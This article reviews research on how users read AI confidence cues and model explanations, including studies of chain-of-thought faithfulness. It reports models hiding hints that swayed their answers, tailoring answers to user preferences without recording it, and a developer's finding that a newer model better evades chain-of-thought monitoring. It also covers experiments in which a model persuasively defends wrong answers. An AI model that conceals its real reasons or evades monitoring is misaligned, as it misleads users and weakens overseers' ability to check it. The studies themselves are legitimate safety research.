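By these figures, a reader should have trusted GPT-4o more when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely". The right-hand column contains weights fitted to one set of questions, not GPT-4o's own definitions of the phrases. A rare phrase can get an extreme weight, so the zero for "likely" shouldn't be read as a success rate. The general pattern is more trustworthy. When Duan and colleagues applied the weights fitted to one model to other models' answers, AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72. A developer could use such a table to translate a model's phrases, but ordinary readers have to rely on their own sense of the words.

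A percentage is less vague than "likely", but users can disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for confidence displays. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several participants switched between meanings during the same interview.

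These readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose an answer about a medicine's side effects is shown with a confidence of 85%. Someone who thinks this means 85% of the answer is accurate may look for the one doubtful sentence and trust the rest, while someone who thinks the AI has already checked the answer may not look for errors at all. Calibration, as researchers measure it, guarantees only that 85% of answers with that score are right.

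### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

Warren and colleagues also ran the largest of these experiments, using data collected in June 2025 from 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant studied one screenshot of a phone conversation for at least 30 seconds. The user in the screenshot asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates under a given force, or what dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, doctors recommend. Half of the answer versions were wrong. For instance, the wrong answer on labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

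The answer came with one of the following:

- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a figure of 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with wording that suggested agreement or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree"

Right and wrong answers alike could carry a high-confidence or a low-confidence cue.

Warren and colleagues found that people gave answers with high-confidence cues an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, and those with low-confidence cues 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The cues therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, but both effects were small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 0.9. The researchers found no significant evidence that the cues worked differently on right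 and wrong answers.

The cues were unrelated to correctness, so they couldn't improve people's judgement overall, but the experiment does show how much weight people gave them. If the two effects add together, perfectly accurate cues would have widened the gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 to 0.3 points, which is still small.

The format of the confidence indicator made little difference. No two formats differed significantly in perceived accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was highest with the plain confidence label and lowest with percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, but the difference was small. On many measures, showing an indicator was no better or worse than showing none.

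Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence cue, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The level of confidence still had some influence, as average trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence cues and 0.41 after low ones. This may be partly because high-confidence cues had raised trust to begin with. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to err on the side of low confidence. Their trust ratings can't show whether that is right, because confidence figures that are too low can also lead people to reject correct answers.

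People rated medical answers as less accurate and trusted them less, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues say that confidence cues also had weaker effects on medical topics, but in their analysis, the effect of confidence level on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly by topic. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident in its health advice, but asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer.

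The setting may have kept the effects small. Participants saw a static screenshot, judged a single answer, and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the indicator. They also couldn't learn from repeated use whether "high confidence" was reliable. Their ratings show first impressions. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine might use the same indicator differently.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

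In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 participants, mostly graduates without medical jobs, to answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Four of the model's eight answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web in a side panel.

A quarter of the participants saw no confidence information. Another group saw a bar with one uncertainty figure for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The last group saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

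| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Right final answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word shading was the only display that significantly increased how often people agreed with the AI. None of the displays significantly changed how accurately people judged its answers. Based on the overall figures, word shading appears to have raised acceptance of right answers from about 83% to 88%, and of wrong answers from about 52% to 58%. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

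If people reacted in the same way to a more accurate AI, one that was right 74% of the time, they would get about two or three more answers right per hundred. They would do so because they followed the AI more often, not because they had become better at spotting mistakes.

The step-by-step diagram reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the extra checking in the other group hadn't helped much on such hard questions. The same drop in checking could do more harm on easier questions that a quick search would answer.

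Showing uncertainty, whether for the whole answer or for each step, made people less sure of their own answers. This may be an improvement, because people who saw no uncertainty information rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 even though a third of their answers were wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that an AI's certainty affects people's confidence in their own decisions. Among participants who saw no explanation, confidence was 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.

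The three displays differed in how finely they divided the answer, how they looked, and how they computed uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that using the same method and design for all three would have been unrealistic. But because the displays differed in all these ways, the experiment can't show whether people agreed more because the cues were on words, because they were red, or because of the scores themselves.

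### Experiments in which confidence helped

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found an improvement on a very similar task. Their 404 participants also answered eight hard medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could use any other source. For some, half the AI's answers contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...". This group agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

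The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers to reject. A plausible explanation is that the hedges prompted people to check other sources, where they found better answers. Such a prompt helps most when the AI is often wrong. With an AI that is right 74% of the time, hedges placed at random would fall mostly on correct answers and could do more harm. Hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers should help more, but the experiment didn't test that.

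It is less clear why Villavicencio and colleagues found no gain, since their participants also had links and web search. Kim and colleagues expressed uncertainty in the answer itself, where it was hard to miss, and in only half of the answers, so it stood out. Villavicencio and colleagues added separate graphics or shading to every answer. They also had fewer participants, many of whom already checked answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes.

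A general warning applies equally to every answer. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust but didn't make people more confident in deciding when to rely on the models. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, and they didn't become more confident in that decision either. The study measured how sure people felt about those decisions, so it doesn't show whether the decisions improved.

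Some of the better results come from simpler AI tasks. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which seeing the AI's confidence as a number helped people classify the sentiment of texts and answer questions more accurately. They also describe a study of house valuation by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which plots of the system's uncertainty made people slow down and think analytically. In such tasks the AI usually gives one label or value, so what the confidence refers to is fairly clear. People can also judge for themselves whether a text is positive or negative, so they can use their own judgment when the AI is unsure.

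Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which Radensky and colleagues varied the accuracy of a music recommender's confidence signals. Accurate signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance, although people might still reject good recommendations.

The effect of highlighting generated text or code seems to depend on what the highlighting is based on. Warren and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers finished faster when the software highlighted code they were likely to edit. Token probabilities are a weaker guide to where edits are needed, since they also vary with wording. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which marking uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

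Microsoft's design guidance for AI products includes first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that...". Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their system's actual users.

### A poor score or a misread one

A confidence display can fail because the confidence score is poor or because people misread a good one. In the earlier example with 100 questions, a user gained four right answers by replacing the 20 answers that the AI had marked "30% confident". If the user thinks 30% is the share of the answer that comes from a cited source, they may keep all 20 and gain nothing. They also gain nothing if the AI marks every answer "74% confident", however well they understand percentages. The user ends up with the same number of right answers in both cases, so that number can't show whether the developer should fix the display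 or the confidence score.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well readers' estimates did the same. The scores did reasonably well, but readers' estimates did poorly because the models' default text didn't convey the scores. Readers did better when the wording matched the scores, though still not as well as the scores themselves.

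The other experiments are harder to interpret in this way. Warren et al. and Kim et al. deliberately attached their cues to both right and wrong answers, so their results show how people react to a cue, not how much a good score would help. Villavicencio et al. used real scores but chose not to calibrate them, because current systems are often overconfident too. They suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason accuracy didn't improve. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers, a problem better displays would not have solved, and became less willing to rely on it.

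Other remedies are needed when people misread the confidence a model expresses. If answers introduced with "very likely" are right about a third of the time, a developer can replace that phrase with one that people understand as doubtful, without changing the model. For percentages, Warren and colleagues propose telling users what the figure represents and what evidence it is based on. One of their interviewees suggested marking the less certain parts of an answer so that people know what to check.

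Even someone who reads a good confidence score correctly has to compare it with their own chance of being right, which they may not know well. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident in the final answers, but got half of them right.

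## Do a model's explanations show how it reached its answer?

Explanations are meant to show why a model gave an answer, which a confidence figure doesn't do. Researchers use the word "explanation" for three things: scores for how much each part of the input influenced the answer, the model's own written reasons, and accounts of the computation inside the model. Any of these can look sensible and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

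### Scores for parts of the input

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when applications close, pastes in last year's notice, and adds "I think it's Friday". The model answers "Friday", and the user wants to know how much the notice and the remark each contributed. Software can remove either text and run the model again. In this invented case, the probability of "Friday" changes as follows:

| Text given with the question | Probability of "Friday" |
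|---|---|
| nothing | 20% |
| notice | 50% |
| remark | 40% |
| notice and remark | 90% |

The notice adds 30 points without the remark and 50 points with it. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages a text's contribution over all the orders in which the texts could be added. Two texts can be added in two orders, so the notice gets (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40 points and the remark gets (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30. These add up to 70 points, the whole rise from 20% to 90%.

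For *n* pieces of input, the value of piece *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other pieces. |*S*| is the number of pieces in the set, and *v* is the model's output when given only those pieces. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in *S* come before *i*. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

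The scores of 40 and 30 don't show that part of the increase depends on having both texts. Separately, the texts add 30 and 20 points. Another 20 points appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for single words can't show that match, so researchers have also developed scores for pairs and groups of words. Even those don't show what the model did with the text, such as whether it mistook last year's notice for a current one.

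### Reasons the model writes itself

Chatbot users mostly see explanations in the model's own words. In the earlier example, the explanation was that the agency always closes its rounds on the last Friday of the month. That may be true, and if so, it would justify the answer. But if the model would have answered "Monday" without the user's remark, then the remark decided the answer, and the explanation doesn't mention it.

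Reasoning that comes before an answer can have the same flaw. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after its conclusion is settled. For example, a model may be almost certain to answer "Friday" before it writes any reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that written explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, and that a model's tendency to agree with the user can produce coherent but misleading reasons.

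### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of an answer, so they plant one. The hint test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, for example with C.
2. Researchers ask the question again and add a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B."
3. If the model now answers B, they conclude that the hint changed its answer.
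4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, they count it as unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

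Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| the model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
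| a professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models were thus more likely to mention hints that resembled cheating than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Ordinary users' prompts are more likely to contain an opinion than a leaked answer key, so the hints they give are more likely to be the kind that models leave out of their explanations.

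The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. As possible reasons, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), classified the same responses in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. In Young's results, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. Comparing how faithful two models' reasoning is therefore requires more than one judge.

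Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing the information. Final answers may also omit the hint for brevity, since they normally leave out most of the reasoning.

What an assistant can find out about its user is a more realistic influence on its answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received signs of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. These signs either summarised the preference or left the model to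 infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Moving the preference from the message to a tool result raised the share of all answers that followed it without recording the decision, by 3 to 21 percentage points on every model. An instruction to name the source of everything that shaped the answer narrowed the gap between message and tool on seven models. On four of those, the gap narrowed mainly because recording got worse for preferences in the user's message.

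### Changing the reasoning text

Another way to test faithfulness is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues asked a model what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then replaced 24% with 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written calculation had evidently affected the answer.

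They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model, which dates from 2023, got 82% to 96% of those science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so its answers seem to have depended on the reasoning mainly where it did poorly without it.

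*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work consistent with this, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. It also cites evidence that models often continue reasoning long after they have reached an answer. Most of a long chain of thought for an easy question may therefore play no part in producing the answer.

Different tests can give conflicting results for the same text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many of their experiments this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. The reasoning had influenced those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than false, since no short text can list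 everything that affected an answer.

This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it does little to help a reader who needs to know about the hint. A professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for B, and those arguments may then lead it to answer B. In that case the text did contribute to the answer, but the reader can't tell why the model argued for B.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. One small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 responses. If the chance were the same for every response to every question, it would be about 13% per response, and most users read only one response. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance of a mention.

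Sampling variation also complicates the hint test. A model that sometimes answers B and sometimes C may switch to B by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive.

### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation states the real grounds for an answer, it should help people predict what the model will do when those grounds change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model sees the case and the answer, then predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.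 The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, with scores from 11% to 37%.

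Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Someone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

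Explanations from the model itself also worked better than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in *Would this change your answer?*, where they trained two small models to predict the effects of prompt changes. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither settles whether models have this self-knowledge.

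Karvonen and colleagues found causes by running the changed prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model answered 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs to `a` and `b`, it made this error only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

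Chatbot users can do a simple version of this. In the deadline example, the user could start a new conversation, leave out "I think it's Friday", and ask several times. If the answer changes to Monday, the remark probably mattered, whatever the original explanation said. The experiment shows which part of the prompt affected the answer but not how the model processed it.

### Tracing the computation inside a model

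Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a model's internal parts produce its output. Researchers at Anthropic described one method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process information at each position. The numbers inside the perceptrons are hard to interpret directly, so the method substitutes something more readable:

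1. Researchers train a component called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the perceptrons. It breaks their activity down into features, most of which are inactive on any given text. A feature might respond to weekdays, for instance.
2. They run a prompt and record the active features. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
3. Software calculates the direct effect of each input token, feature and error term on later features and on the scores of possible next tokens. It draws these effects as arrows in an attribution graph.
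4. Researchers label the features and look for paths from the prompt to the answer.
5. They change a feature's value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "The day after the deadline is a Saturday, so the deadline is a", a graph might show "day after" and "Saturday" activating a feature for the preceding day, which raises the score of "Friday". If the graph is right, switching that feature off should make "Friday" less likely. The open-source software *circuit-tracer* calculates and displays such graphs and lets researchers change the features.

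A graph is still an approximation. The transcoder may compute the same output as the original model in a different way, which is why the last step matters. The error terms stand for computation that nobody has explained. Holding attention fixed also leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) aims to fill that gap. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs only "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

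Other tools translate a model's internal activity into words or lists of labelled features without tracing the connections. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them on ordinary behaviour such as the `randomNum` error. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given prompt change would alter the model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone, and two other models given the same task had similar results.

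The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. The text from one tool described this causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Similar tools have helped researchers find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model, but in those cases unusual internal activity stands out. Circuit tracing is designed to show causal connections, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it.

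### What developers report in 2026

Developers use chains of thought to monitor models for unwanted behaviour. The text only has to contain enough clues to that behaviour, so it can be useful without being completely faithful. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

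OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, it says the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

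Anthropic has been cautious too. Mayne and colleagues quote its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic also hedges most of its findings from internal tools in its reports on that model and on Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. The company uses these tools for questions whose true answer nobody knows, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write so.

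A chain of thought can therefore reveal an influence on the answer, but an influence may be present even if it doesn't appear there. Gema and colleagues measured how much seeing the reasoning helps a monitoring model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detect answers tailored to the user's preferences. When the preference was in the user's message, reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02, to about 0.73. When the preference came from a tool, there was no clear gain.

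### Reasons worth checking anyway

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer. The user can compare the rule about last Fridays with past notices, whatever led the model to write it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and argue that experts should test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations.

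But sound arguments can still be one-sided. If the user's remark biased the model towards Friday, the model may have listed every reason for Friday and left out a notice that the date had changed.

Checking the argument also isn't enough when the question is how the model makes decisions. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant, and the stated reason is that the applicant has only two years of experience. The employer can confirm the two years, but that doesn't show whether the model would have accepted a younger applicant with the same record. To find out, someone has to change only the age and run the model again.

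For some tasks, developers can build the system so that the stated reasoning produces the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program and separate software runs it. A reader can inspect the steps that led to the result, but the model may have mistranslated the question. The method works only for questions that can be written as a program.

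## Do explanations help people notice wrong answers?

In many experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can still give users something to check, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Explanations and sources compared

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people asked in a pilot got it right. An invented AI system called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. It gave the answer alone or added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the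 web.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| with both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers seem more plausible than the right ones.

When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. The paper reports no significant difference between the two increases, so there is no good evidence that explanations made people more selective. They did make people more confident. When Theta was wrong, average confidence in the final answer was 4.92 out of 7 with the answer alone and 5.47 with an explanation. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

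Sources had a different effect. Without an explanation, they lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6, and these effects differed significantly. Most participants never opened a link. When people opened one after a wrong answer, their final answer was right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. This difference may be partly because people who open links are more careful anyway. The links in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

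Explanations look better with a more accurate AI. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 74% of the time, they would get about 55 of 100 questions right with the answer alone, 62 with an explanation, 63 with sources and 65 with both. With an explanation, they would accept about eight more right answers and miss about one more error than with the answer alone. The gain comes from following the AI more often, and someone who accepted every answer would do better still, getting 74 right.

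### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. With no explanation, agreement averaged 73.2%.

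Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, but a visible contradiction roughly cancelled that increase. Even so, about seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation undermined. Kim and colleagues had expected most people to be able to notice the problem, because the texts were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge.

ChatGPT produced the contradictions on its own, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in some other way. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it's unclear whether people would reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation. This matters for one of the paper's proposals, software that finds and highlights contradictions. Such software would help only if contradictions are more common in explanations of wrong answers than of right ones.

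### What an explanation adds to the answer

Someone who sees an answer and an explanation together may be reacting to either. The experiment mentioned earlier from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* showed them one at a time. Its 27 participants solved puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could change their own answer after seeing each.

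| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| after the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| after the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In an experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer improved accuracy without making participants more confident. Seeing the explanation then made them more confident but didn't improve their accuracy. In an analysis of 206 puzzle attempts, participants who had seen a wrong AI answer were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. These figures combine results for text explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and heatmaps of the image areas that influenced a specialised model. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

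The pattern may be similar when users ask a chatbot for more explanation. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons the answer might be wrong. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

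An experiment with a different task had a much better result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* also gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. In this table, "errors corrected" is the share of wrong AI answers that participants replaced with the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Total right |
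|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's explanation accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They also beat the AI's score of 60%, which no other group did. This is the clearest evidence here that explanations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

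That result comes from 20 people per group and only four wrong AI answers. The paper also prints identical test statistics for errors corrected and for total accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. Separate comparisons support the gain in accuracy, but the evidence on errors corrected is weaker. A parallel experiment with the visual puzzles found no such benefit. People who read the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of the four groups with AI help, although the differences weren't significant.

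### Stories, sales pitches and defences of wrong answers

A model can write an explanation in almost any style, including a persuasive one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style affects people's decisions. The 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation of the prediction, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

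People's decisions were about equally accurate in all groups, and only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI's predictions. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

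Following the AI more often didn't improve people's accuracy, even though the AI was right about 70% of the time. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and those who also read an explanation were worse at it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so its findings need further testing.

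In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a model defend answers the researchers knew were wrong. They wanted to study attackers who can rewrite an AI's explanation but can't change its answer. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI answer and explanation, and rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong.

Participants also said what they based their trust on for each question, and in about 65% of cases it was the explanation. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that wasn't significant. When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

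People did better overall than the near-tie between 4.53 and 4.59 suggests, because those averages leave out everyone who relied on what they knew. Across all cases, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The gap varied with the question. On easy questions, trust averaged 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones, but on hard questions people trusted the wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, where the averages were 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones.

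Explanations that gave citations and statistics in a neutral tone were among the most effective at keeping trust in wrong answers high. Flattery and emotional language were generally less effective. This fits the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which extremely persuasive explanations had a weak effect. Readers may be better at resisting obvious attempts to persuade them than explanations that sound like an ordinary expert.

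Fan and colleagues measured trust, but not whether people would have acted on the answers. They also had no group without explanations, so their results can't show whether the explanations raised trust in wrong answers or just failed to lower it. Before the experiment, they used automatic judges and manual review to discard the least trustworthy explanations, as a determined attacker might, so ordinary errors may come with less convincing explanations.

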